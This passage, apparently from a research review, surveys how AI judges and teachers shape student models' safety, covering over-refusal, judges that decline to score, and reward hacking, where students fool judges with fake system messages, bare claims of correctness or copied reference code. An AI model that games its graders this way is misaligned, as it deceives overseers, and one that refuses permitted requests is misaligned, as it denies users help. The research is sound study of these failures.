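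As with OPSA, the untrained student is a fair comparison because unedited teachers would have left it unchanged, so the drop from 602 to 66 must come from the teachers' erasure. The student and all the teachers started from the same parameters, so the result doesn't show that erasure would pass as easily to a different kind of image model.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ESD to make the teachers, and the student inherited a weaker constraint from a weaker teacher. The original model's pictures contained 621 exposed body parts, the teacher's contained 357 and the student's 356.

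The headline results for FLUX seem to combine figures from two stages of training. After 1,000 rounds, the student's rate of nudity on I2P was 11.0% of the original model's, but it still drew the erased objects in 5.2% of pictures. After 4,000 rounds, it drew the objects in only 0.6% of pictures, but its nudity rate had risen to 12.8% of the original model's. These differences are small compared with the overall effect, but no single version of the student in that comparison achieved both best figures.

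Sun and colleagues also tried adding the original FLUX Schnell as a thirteenth teacher alongside the erased ones, to preserve the quality of other pictures. It supervised the student only on captions of everyday photographs, from which the researchers had removed words related to the erased concepts. The student's nudity rate on I2P rose from 11.3% to 32.6% of the original model's rate. Many of the captions described people, and the researchers think this overlap with nudity weakened its erasure. They brought the figure back down to 11.0% by reducing the original model's influence whenever the student fell behind on a concept.

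## AI judges that favor refusals or refuse to judge

If the phone company has the large model grade the small model's answers instead of writing answers for it to copy, the large model's constraint can reach the small model only through the grades it gives or withholds. In the best-known case of safety training with an AI judge, the judge had no such constraint.

### The judge in Constitutional AI

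Bai and colleagues at Anthropic developed *Constitutional AI*, a method for training a harmless model without human labels of which answers are harmful. People supply only 16 written principles (the "constitution") and a few worked examples.

The first stage starts with a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback. In one example, a user asks it for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and it recommends an app. The researchers ask the model what is harmful about its answer, and it replies that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. When they ask for a rewrite, it advises the user against hacking. The researchers ran four rounds of criticism and rewriting on each of about 183,000 harmful prompts, picking a principle at random each time. They then took a fresh pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text, and trained it on the rewritten answers and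 the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts.

The second stage adds a judge. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate *feedback model* reads the conversation, one of the principles, and the two answers, labeled (A) and (B). Its prompt ends with "The answer is:", and the researchers record the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ that it gives to the two labels. The preference for the first answer is

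$$q_A = \frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}$$

If the feedback model gives (A) a probability of 0.6 and (B) 0.2, then $q_A$ is 0.75. The researchers trained a preference model on these values and on about 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness. The preference model then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

The feedback model was usually a pretrained model, or the helpful-only model in a variant that reasoned before choosing. Neither had safety training, so the student's caution can't have come from a constraint in the judge. It came from the written principles, the rewritten answers in the first stage, and whatever the feedback model had learned about harm from ordinary text. People who compared the models found the final one significantly more harmless than the first-stage model, so the second stage also contributed.

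*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence on how much of this came from the wording of the principles. It replaced the detailed principles with a single one, roughly to do whatever is best for humanity. The feedback model was again a pretrained one, and the student started from a model trained only to be helpful, so the drift penalty had no earlier refusals to preserve. Human raters found this student almost as harmless as one trained with the more detailed principles.

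A principle that short can't list what counts as harm, so the judge must have supplied most of the detail. Kundu and colleagues see this as a drawback, because it leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. A judge's understanding of harm can therefore shape a student's constraints, even if the judge would never refuse anything.

Human judges can also favor refusals. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harm, often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues think this happened because they had told workers only to choose the more harmless answer, and an evasive answer is harmless. The model trained with the AI judge was almost never evasive, although too much training made it preachy.

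### Harmlessness scores from other judges

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly compared AI and human feedback. The researchers used Google's PaLM 2 Large to judge answers and trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 on the results. The judge had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning. For each pair of answers, the researchers recorded the probabilities the judge gave to "1" and "2", then swapped the order of the answers and averaged the two results, because models tend to favor one position.

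Human evaluators rated 88% of the student's answers harmless after training with AI feedback, compared with 76% after training with human feedback and 64% before either kind of training. The AI judge's labels matched the human harmlessness labels only about 70% of the time. Feedback from a judge whose labels often differ from people's can evidently still produce a student that people consider safer, perhaps because the human labels were inconsistent.

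These figures provide little evidence about inheritance. Lee and colleagues asked the judge about harm directly, and they did not train an otherwise identical student with a judge that differed only in its safety training. A harmless rate also counts refusing a harmless request as a full success.

More recent training methods are designed to make the student safe without making it curt. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), the model in training also acts as the judge. It checks each answer for ten kinds of harm, such as self-harm and help with crimes, with separate instructions for each kind. An unsafe answer scores −1, a safe one 1.25, and a safe and friendly one 2.5. If the student wrote one answer of each kind, their advantages under GRPO would be −1.32, 0.23 and 1.09, so training would slightly favor a curt refusal. Once the student stops writing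 unsafe answers, the curt refusal has the lowest score in the group, and training discourages it.

### How judges rate refusals

A company that uses a commercial chat model as a judge gets a safety-tuned judge. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) tested whether such judges treat refusals differently than people do. Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge nearly 50,000 comparisons that users had already judged on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. A classifier separated *ethical refusals*, which cite harm or rules, from *technical refusals*, which cite a limitation such as having no access to current news.

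The first three rows of the table show how often each kind of answer won its comparison. The last two show how much a refusal changed an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for the answer's length, its similarity to the prompt, and the kind of answer it was compared with.

| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, wins (%) | 36 | 46 | 50 |
| Ethical refusals, wins (%) | 8 | 31 | 27 |
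| Technical refusals, wins (%) | 16 | 27 | 24 |
| Effect of an ethical refusal (points) | −32 | −12 | −23 |
| Effect of a technical refusal (points) | −20 | −20 | −29 |

The raw win rates exaggerate the difference, because the AI judges declared far fewer ties than users did and so gave every kind of answer more wins. When ties are excluded, ethical refusals won 14% of comparisons judged by users, 38% of those judged by GPT-4o and 32% of those judged by Llama. Technical refusals won 26%, 31% and 27%, respectively. So the AI judges were much more lenient than users toward ethical refusals and about as strict toward technical ones.

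Pasch suggests that models trained to value safety treat an ethical refusal as a sign of good behavior. The contrast with technical refusals supports this, since a general preference for short or impersonal answers should have helped both kinds. The judges didn't reward every sign of caution, though. Helpful answers with an ethical disclaimer lost 6 points with users, 5 with GPT-4o and 11 with Llama.

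Both judges had safety training, so the study can't show that this training caused their leniency toward refusals. Even a judge without it might be more patient than a user whose question was just refused. Some of the users probably asked for harmful things, and in those cases a judge that preferred the refusal may have been right. Pasch takes no position on whose verdicts were better.

### From lenient grades to over-refusal

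Both judges still preferred ordinary answers to refusals on average, so training with them wouldn't necessarily make a student refuse more. A short calculation shows what their leniency could do. If training with a reward $r$ and a drift penalty of strength $\beta$ runs until it can't improve any further, the student ends up at

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

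Training raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its reward. A reward model trained on comparisons usually sets the difference between two answers' rewards equal to the log-odds that one beats the other. If refusals win $w$ times as often as they lose, training multiplies the student's odds of refusing by $w^{1/\beta}$.

For ethical refusals in Pasch's data, $w$ is 0.16 with users, 0.62 with GPT-4o and 0.46 with Llama. Suppose a student refuses 10% of requests before training and $\beta$ is 1. After training, it would refuse 1.7% with users' preferences, 6.4% with GPT-4o's and 4.9% with Llama's. All three reduce refusals, but training on the AI judges' preferences leaves about three to four times as many as training on users'.

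This example treats all requests alike, but $w$ will differ between them. On any request where the judge prefers the refusal more often than not, $w$ is above 1 and training makes the student refuse more. If the request is harmless, the student learns to over-refuse. GPT-4o's average of 0.62 is compatible with many such requests, perhaps medical or legal questions that sound alarming.

A judge's preference for refusals doesn't always make the student refuse, however. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model safer with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In one attempt, each pair set a refusal against the model's own harmful answer. The model learned to rank the refusal first almost perfectly, yet it still refused none of 16 new harmful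 requests. The later version, trained on written refusals, refused 97.2% of 218 such requests.

### An audit of preference labels

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, tested more directly whether a judge's labels lead to over-refusal. They used Llama-3.3-70B to label pairs of answers in two ways. In the first, it acted as an ordinary judge, reading a request and an answer and returning a verdict such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance". In the second, it answered only narrow questions, such as what the request was about, whether it asked for a method, and whether the answer was a refusal. Eight fixed rules then turned these responses into a verdict. The ordinary judge had the same rules in words. In both cases, a fixed ranking of the verdicts determined the preferred answer.

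The judge reversed 93 of the 443 rule-based labels. Lyu and Rahmani then used DPO to train Gemma-4-12B five times on each set of labels. The table shows how often the model refused 1,319 harmless prompts that sound unsafe and 655 harmful ones.

| Training labels | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.2 | 86.1 |
| Judge | 45.6 | 84.8 |
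| Fixed rules | 40.5 | 85.0 |

The judge's labels didn't measurably change over-refusal, while the rule-based labels cut it by nearly 5 points. Most of the rule-based labels ranked a helpful answer above an unjustified refusal, so many of the judge's reversals probably favored the refusal.

A third set of labels suggests a reason that has little to do with the judge's own constraint. These labels came from the same fixed rules, but the model described the request while also reading the answer. The student trained on them refused 44.6% of the harmless prompts, almost as many as the student trained on the judge's labels. In 291 of the 481 initial pairs, the model described the same request differently depending on which answer it was reading. A refusal may make a harmless question look dangerous, and a judge that reads both may then consider the refusal justified. If so, a judge could teach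 over-refusal simply by misreading requests.

Lyu and Rahmani call the comparison exploratory. They chose the pairs partly with the rule-based method, so the judge might do better on pairs it chose itself. They also counted refusals by searching for fixed phrases near the start of each answer.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

A safety score can't distinguish a necessary refusal from a needless one, because both are safe. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, respond by giving the student several rewards that pull in different directions. On harmless prompts, the student earns a reward for being helpful. On harmful prompts, it earns a reward for a safe final answer and, more surprisingly, one for harmful reasoning before that answer. With $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer, the rewards on harmful prompts are

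$$r_h(z)=\min\big(m(z),\,0.3\big),\qquad r_s(y)=1-m(y)$$

where $m$ is the highest harmfulness score that a moderation classifier gives the text. The cap of 0.3 limits how much the student gains from harmful reasoning.

Harmful reasoning is rewarded because models seldom use their reasoning to work out whether a request is dangerous. Kim and Kumar gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models. The models' reasoning mostly stayed safe, and when it became harmful, the final answer tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar argue that a model that explores what a harmful response would involve, and can still return to a safe answer, will be better at recognizing requests that only sound harmful.

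With the two rewards added together and the total applied to the whole output, the reasoning became increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. One weakness of using the total is that it can hide differences between attempts. Suppose one attempt earns 0.3 for its reasoning and 0.6 for its answer, while another earns 0 and 0.9. Both total 0.9, so GRPO doesn't favor the safer answer. With separate rewards, training favors the reasoning in the first attempt and the answer in the second.

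SEAR-1.5B, the model trained with separate rewards, had the best balance between safety and over-refusal among the tested open models of its size. It performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier method. It was also more robust when an attacker wrote harmful reasoning for it to continue.

This doesn't fully solve the problem of lenient judges, because half of the helpfulness reward comes from a GPT-5-mini judge. If that judge is as lenient toward ethical refusals as GPT-4o was, a needless refusal will lower the student's reward less than it should. The student's reasoning may also contain material that its final answer leaves out, which matters if users can see the reasoning.

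### Judges that decline

A judge can also return no verdict. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected responses to 100 sensitive statements from the web and developer versions of Gemini and ChatGPT to see which version's responses were more restricted. They planned to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, but it blocked every attempt at this comparison, citing safety, so they used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash had itself responded to the same statements, so a model that will discuss a sensitive subject won't necessarily grade answers about it.

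AI judges that do give a verdict can still judge poorly. When asked which version of ChatGPT had held back more, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators 47% of the time and Claude only 14%.

Refusals to judge can easily go unnoticed. Menezes and colleagues found that their judge, Claude, declined to score two of the six safety questions in a standard test, regardless of the answers. The software averaged the other four scores without reporting that two were missing, and the same thing had happened in eight earlier sets of results. *JudgeSense* (2026) describes how companies also label these refusals differently. Anthropic reports a refusal as the reason the model stopped, services that follow OpenAI's format report a content filter, and Google reports a safety or copying problem. Software written for one format may overlook the others.

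The gaps also tend to fall where safety matters most. Lyu and Rahmani asked Llama to describe, but not answer, 200 prompts that people had already annotated. It described 96% of them, but for the other eight it wrote a refusal or a message encouraging the user to seek help. All eight were among the 22 self-harm prompts annotated as harmful, so Llama failed on 36% of that group. It described all 19 self-harm prompts that only sounded harmful.

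Some of these refusals may come from a filter around the model rather than from its training. Menezes and colleagues attribute Claude's refusals to a safety layer in Anthropic's interface, and Lipphardt and colleagues describe Gemini's as automatic blocks. In such cases, a missing verdict isn't evidence that the judge itself has a constraint, but it affects the student the same way.

### What a missing verdict teaches

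Suppose a student writes four answers to one request, and the judge scores two of them 0.3 and declines to score the other two. How the developer's software handles the unscored answers can reverse what the student learns. The table illustrates this with hypothetical numbers, using GRPO's advantage.

| Treatment of declined answers | Scores | Advantages of scored answers | Advantages of declined answers |
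|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.3, 0.3 | 0, 0 | none |
| Score them 0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Score them 0.5 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

Dropping the declined answers teaches the student nothing from this request. Scoring them 0 discourages them, while a seemingly neutral 0.5 rewards them because the other answers scored lower. Even 0.31 would have the same effect, since dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference.

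The best way to handle an answer the judge declines to score depends on why it declined. If the declined answers were the most harmful ones, a score of 0 passes the judge's constraint on to the student, while 0.5 trains the student to write answers so harmful that the judge won't score them. But if the judge declined a careful answer about overdoses because of its subject, a score of 0 penalizes good work. The student would learn to avoid answers that the judge declines, and the easiest way to do that may be to refuse.

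The choice matters much less if the judge decides whether to score an answer based only on the request. Claude declined the same two questions regardless of the answers. When a judge does this, all four answers lack a score, and replacing the missing scores with any constant gives each answer an advantage of zero. The student then gets no safety training on the subjects the judge avoids. A developer could check which situation applies by counting the groups in which the judge scores some answers but not others.

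No published study appears to have compared these treatments for a judge's refusals, but several have measured parts of the problem. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) show that equal scores can waste most training steps. They trained a model to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. One automatic checker tested only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Nearly every explanation did, so the scores were equal and the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. The quality of its explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.714 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With a checker that also tested the reasons, quality rose to an average of 0.871.

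Dropping answers can help if their scores are unreliable. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with scores from two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1. When they averaged the two scores, the student reached 0.307 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. It reached 0.347 when they instead gave an advantage of zero to the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, in effect dropping them. So changing how a small share of answers is treated can noticeably change the student. But disagreement between judges gives little information about an answer, while a judge's refusal may be a sign that the answer is harmful.

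The closest study of missing verdicts is *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which deals with mathematics. A student writes several answers to a problem, and a proof checker tests the most common one. When the check is inconclusive, giving every answer zero would stop the student from learning, and rewarding the most common answer could reinforce a shared mistake. *JURY-RL* instead penalizes the most common answer and scores the others by how often each appears. This wouldn't work for a judge's refusals, because how often an answer appears is weak evidence of whether it is harmful.

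Developers can avoid many missing verdicts by reading the judge's probabilities for the possible verdicts instead of having it write one, as Bai and colleagues and Lee and colleagues did. A judge that would have written an apology still assigns some probability to (A) and (B). But this can turn a refusal into a nearly meaningless preference. If the judge assigns 0.02 to (A), 0.01 to (B), and almost all the rest to the start of a refusal, dividing each verdict's probability by their sum still gives a 67% preference for the first answer. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which Gemini's interface didn't give Liu and colleagues, and it can't help when a filter blocks the request before it reaches the judge.

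## Whether optimization finds the gaps in a critic

A judge can also be wrong. The judge in an earlier example gave phishing emails low scores unless they claimed to be for staff training. That exception is a *gap*, a kind of output that the judge accepts but its constraint should rule out. How common such outputs become in training depends on how hard the developer optimizes and how often the student writes them to begin with.

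### How a small difference in reward grows

As in the earlier calculation about lenient judges, full optimization of a reward $r$ with drift penalty $\beta$ leads to $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so the balance of reward and penalty must be the same for every answer:

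$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=c(x)$$

Here $c(x)$ doesn't depend on the answer, and solving for $\pi^*$ gives the formula. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists know this result as the Boltzmann distribution, and that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Suppose the answer in the gap has a starting probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1.0, while every other answer has a reward of 0.8. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the gap answer by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or 7.4, and its probability rises to only 0.7%. If $\beta$ is 0.02, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the probability rises to 96%. The table also includes an answer that starts out a thousand times rarer.

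| Drift penalty $\beta$ | Final share, starting at 1 in 1,000 (%) | Final share, starting at 1 in 1,000,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0007 |
| 0.05 | 5.2 | 0.005 |
| 0.03 | 44 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 96 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9 | 99.8 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.02 could therefore take answers that exploit a gap from rare to nearly all of the output. Rarity gives little protection in this formula, since halving $\beta$ makes up for a starting probability a thousand times lower. It gives more protection in practice, because a student can't be rewarded for an answer it never writes. A run of 300 steps with 256 answers per step produces 76,800 answers, so a one-in-a-million answer has about a 7% chance of appearing at least once.

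Training responds only to differences in reward, so if the judge scores the gap answer 0.8, the same as every other answer, its share stays at 0.1%. A student won't learn to write the harmful answers a judge wrongly passes unless they score higher than the alternatives, which on a harmful prompt include refusing.

### When more optimization makes answers worse

Researchers had often seen models get worse when optimized against a flawed score, but had rarely measured the effect because human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

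The large model's score, which they call the *gold* score, rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the small reward model. The first formula is for writing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score, and the second is for reinforcement learning. With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than they were before any optimization. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

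Larger reward models and more training data helped. A larger student started out better but did not overoptimize more. The drift penalty only had the effect of stopping training early. It limited how far the student moved but did not change the gold score at any given distance.

Gao and colleagues give two reasons why the scores diverge. Random error in the small reward model wastes part of the optimization, but on its own would only make the gold score rise more slowly. They attribute the gold score's decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its score no longer tracks quality. A gap in a safety judge is the same kind of failure, because the judge's score does not track safety for the answers that fall in the gap.

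Later studies extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the gain grows roughly as

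$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fit closely. Ignoring constants, a hundred times as much data increases the gain by only about a quarter, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.83 to 3.55. The formula also implies that a developer should let the student drift further only as fast as the logarithm of the data grows. Beyond that limit, optimization mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes.

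Constitutional AI (Bai et al.) showed a version of the problem in safety training. Students trained for too long became overly harsh toward people who made harmful requests, or added the same stock reassurance to most of their answers. One student, asked whether white people are superior to other races, correctly said no and then told the user that they were valued and worthy. The answer wasn't harmful, but the student had overused wording that the preference model scored highly.

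Some of the remedies made the judge's preferences less extreme. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the student learned to give more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. If the judge gives one answer a 95% probability of being better, the limit lowers the log-odds from 2.9 to 0.4, which shrinks the difference in reward about sevenfold. In the formula for the optimum, that has the same effect on the pair as a $\beta$ about seven times as large. They also rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and used 16 principles instead of one. They assessed most of these improvements by reading the answers and did not measure each one separately.

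### Which gap a student finds first

A judge may have many gaps, and a student won't necessarily exploit the widest one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which gap a student would exploit first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on math problems using GRPO with no drift penalty. The only reward came from a judge model that compared each answer with the correct one. Judges of this kind sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics. The researchers studied 14 types of these answers, including stray symbols, random characters, bare claims of being correct, fake system messages, and phrases that introduce reasoning but give none.

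Their prediction rests on a pattern's *exposure*, which is how often the student produces the pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Each training step used 32 problems with 8 answers each, or 256 answers, so the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step is

$$256\times p\times \text{FPR}$$

where $p$ is the share of the student's answers that fit the pattern and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of those that the judge accepts. Here is an example with made-up rates:

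| Pattern | Student's answers (%) | Accepted by the judge (%) | Rewarded per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim of being correct | 1 | 90 | 2.3 |
| Introduction with no reasoning | 4 | 40 | 4.1 |
| Random characters | 6 | 5 | 0.8 |

The student should first exploit the judge by writing an introduction with no reasoning, although the judge accepts a bare claim more readily than such an introduction, and the student writes random characters more often than it writes one.

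Only 19 of the student's 174,760 natural answers fit any of these patterns. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the student on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They made three versions of the student, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This let them vary how often the student produced a pattern without changing how often the judge accepted it.

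Lyu and colleagues did 36 main training runs with seven judges, including three control runs with no planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers that fit it and fooled the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two successive tests. Models exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest starting frequency in only 2. In five runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest starting frequency.

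Exposure also predicted the timing. The researchers fitted the step $t$ at which exploitation began to the exposure $x$, in rewarded answers per step:

$$\log t = 5.64-1.03\log x$$

Doubling the exposure therefore roughly halves the wait. In the made-up example, the introduction with no reasoning would take over at about step 66, and the bare claim alone at about step 119. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the 300 steps of a main run. Without planting, even a judge that accepted every pattern would have given an exposure below 0.03. If the fit held that far, which is doubtful, exploitation would begin after about 10,000 steps.

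Planting 14 patterns at once replaced about a quarter of the examples, which is far from normal training. In six more runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, in a combined 3% to 3.8% of examples, and recorded their predictions before training. They chose pairs in which the false-positive rate or the frequency alone would predict the wrong pattern. Exposure predicted the right one all six times. In one run, the student falsely claimed authority in 2.1% of answers and the judge accepted 61% of these, while a rival pattern appeared in 0.6% of answers and was accepted 90% of the time. The false claims of authority took over at step 60, compared with a prediction of step 82 and a predicted range of 44 to 153.

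Exposure predicts only the first takeover. In six runs, a second pattern rose later, and each time the judge accepted it more readily than the first. This fits the formula for the optimum, because without a drift penalty the answer with the highest reward should eventually dominate. But that can happen only if the student keeps producing that answer. In one run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had already disappeared from the student's answers, and it never came back.

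### Why hard prompts matter

Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. The student exploited gaps in the critic only on the hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. This happened in seven of the 12 pairs.

The way GRPO computes advantage explains much of this. Suppose the judge accepts a meaningless answer, and the other seven answers to the same problem are wrong and get no reward. The meaningless answer then has an advantage of 2.47. If the judge also accepts four of the other answers, the advantage is only 0.72. On average, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

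A pattern also has to fool the judge more often than the student's average answer earns a reward. Otherwise training discourages it, however often it appears. The random characters in the example would probably disappear, since the judges initially accepted about 20% of the student's answers to hard problems and the characters fool them only 5% of the time.

*Kevin* (2025) describes the same effect in a model trained to write fast GPU programs. When the tasks were too hard for it, the model copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. The copies were probably the only answers to earn a reward, so GRPO strongly reinforced them. Starting from a more capable model reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

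Applying these results to gaps in refusals is an inference, because Lyu and colleagues used one small student, planted patterns, and judges that graded mathematics. A safety gap may not need planting, because a student with no safety training often writes harmful answers, and some will happen to take a form the judge accepts. If 2% of its answers to harmful prompts are framed as training exercises and the judge passes 80% of those, the exposure is 4.1 with 256 answers per step.

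A student might also be less likely to exploit a safety judge than a mathematics judge. If it can't solve a hard math problem, it can earn the reward only through an exploit, but any student that can write a refusal can easily satisfy a safety judge. Once it refuses most harmful requests, the judge accepts nearly every answer, so an exploit adds little reward. The risk should be greatest while the student rarely refuses, or when the reward favors answering over refusing.

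### Using a safety judge as the reward

The closest direct test is in Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The researchers used Qwen3Guard, which classifies text as safe, unsafe or controversial, to train Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts, including disguised ones. In one version, Qwen3-4B received a reward of 1 if the classifier labeled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. In the other, a second model scored helpfulness, but an unsafe answer could score no higher than −10 and a refusal no higher than −5.

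To avoid rewarding the student for fooling Qwen3Guard, the researchers tested safety with two other models, Qwen3-235B (a large general model) and WildGuard (a small safety classifier). The table gives the results when the student answered without written reasoning.

| Reward | Safe according to Qwen3-235B (%) | Safe according to WildGuard (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 |
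| Safety only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Safety and helpfulness | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 |

With the safety reward alone, the student learned to refuse almost everything. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the student must have refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts. Optimization exploited a weakness in the reward, which had no penalty for needless refusals. There is no sign that the student found harmful answers that the classifier classified as safe.

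The second reward creates a stronger incentive to find such answers. A refusal lowers the student's reward by at least 5 points, so the highest-scoring response to a harmful prompt is an answer that the classifier passes and the helpfulness model scores highly. That could be a careful, safe answer or a harmful one that the classifier misses. After training, WildGuard flagged only 1.9% of the answers as unsafe, but Qwen3-235B flagged 13.5%, about seven times as many. Before training, Qwen3-235B had flagged about 1.5 times as many as WildGuard.

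The student may have learned to write harmful answers that small classifiers miss. But training could also have removed the obviously harmful answers and left borderline ones, on which a stricter judge and a more lenient one would disagree. Qwen3Guard's verdicts on the remaining unsafe answers would help distinguish these explanations, but the report doesn't include them.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, also found that students exploit a safety reward by refusing too often. Their students chose whether to answer or refuse questions about pictures. The reward came from fixed rules that strongly favored refusing, so the study did not test a safety-tuned critic. A separate large model flagged reward exploitation in 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter student's responses to clear-cut questions, and in 48.1% when the set included ambiguous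 ones.

A larger student, with 32 billion parameters, exploited the reward less often, in 18.3% of its answers, but 54.9% of its answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning. Comparing its answers with reference answers lowered the exploitation rate to 11.9%. Yao and colleagues conclude that a developer needs a better reward even for a large student.

### Stronger judges

A more capable judge might have fewer gaps. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, first had a model judge its own work on an arithmetic puzzle, in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5-7B was both the student and the judge, but only the student was trained. Under three of the four sets of instructions given to the judge, the student learned to fool it with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. Under the most explicit set, the student improved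 by about 20 percentage points, about as much as it did with an automatic checker.

They then used GPT-4o to judge the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 on integration problems from a university competition. The model's score rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o scored only 42% on the same problems. GPT-4o also resisted attempts to fool it and was much less sensitive to how the researchers worded its instructions. A judge evidently doesn't have to be better at solving problems than the model it judges, perhaps because checking an integral is easier than finding it.

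This is encouraging, but Simonds and colleagues stopped the GPT-4o run because of its cost while the student was still improving, so a student could still find a gap with longer training. They leave open whether models will improve at fooling judges faster than judges improve at noticing.

A judge's general capability is also an unreliable guide to its gaps. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the hardest judge to fool was xVerify, a specialist with only half a billion parameters, which accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. Qwen3.6, with 35 billion parameters, rejected nearly every pattern but accepted a lone symbol on 84.7% of problems. In another comparison, a judge fine-tuned for checking answers was more accurate on ordinary answers than the original version, 97.9% compared with 93.3%, but students exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. A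 developer who picks the most accurate judge may therefore pick one that is easier to exploit.

### Giving the judge an opponent to listen to

In *debate*, a second player points out flaws to the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with a student based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The student solves a math problem, an opponent criticizes the solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favor the student, the student gets a reward of 0.75 and the opponent gets 0.25. The same model plays both student and opponent and learns from both roles.

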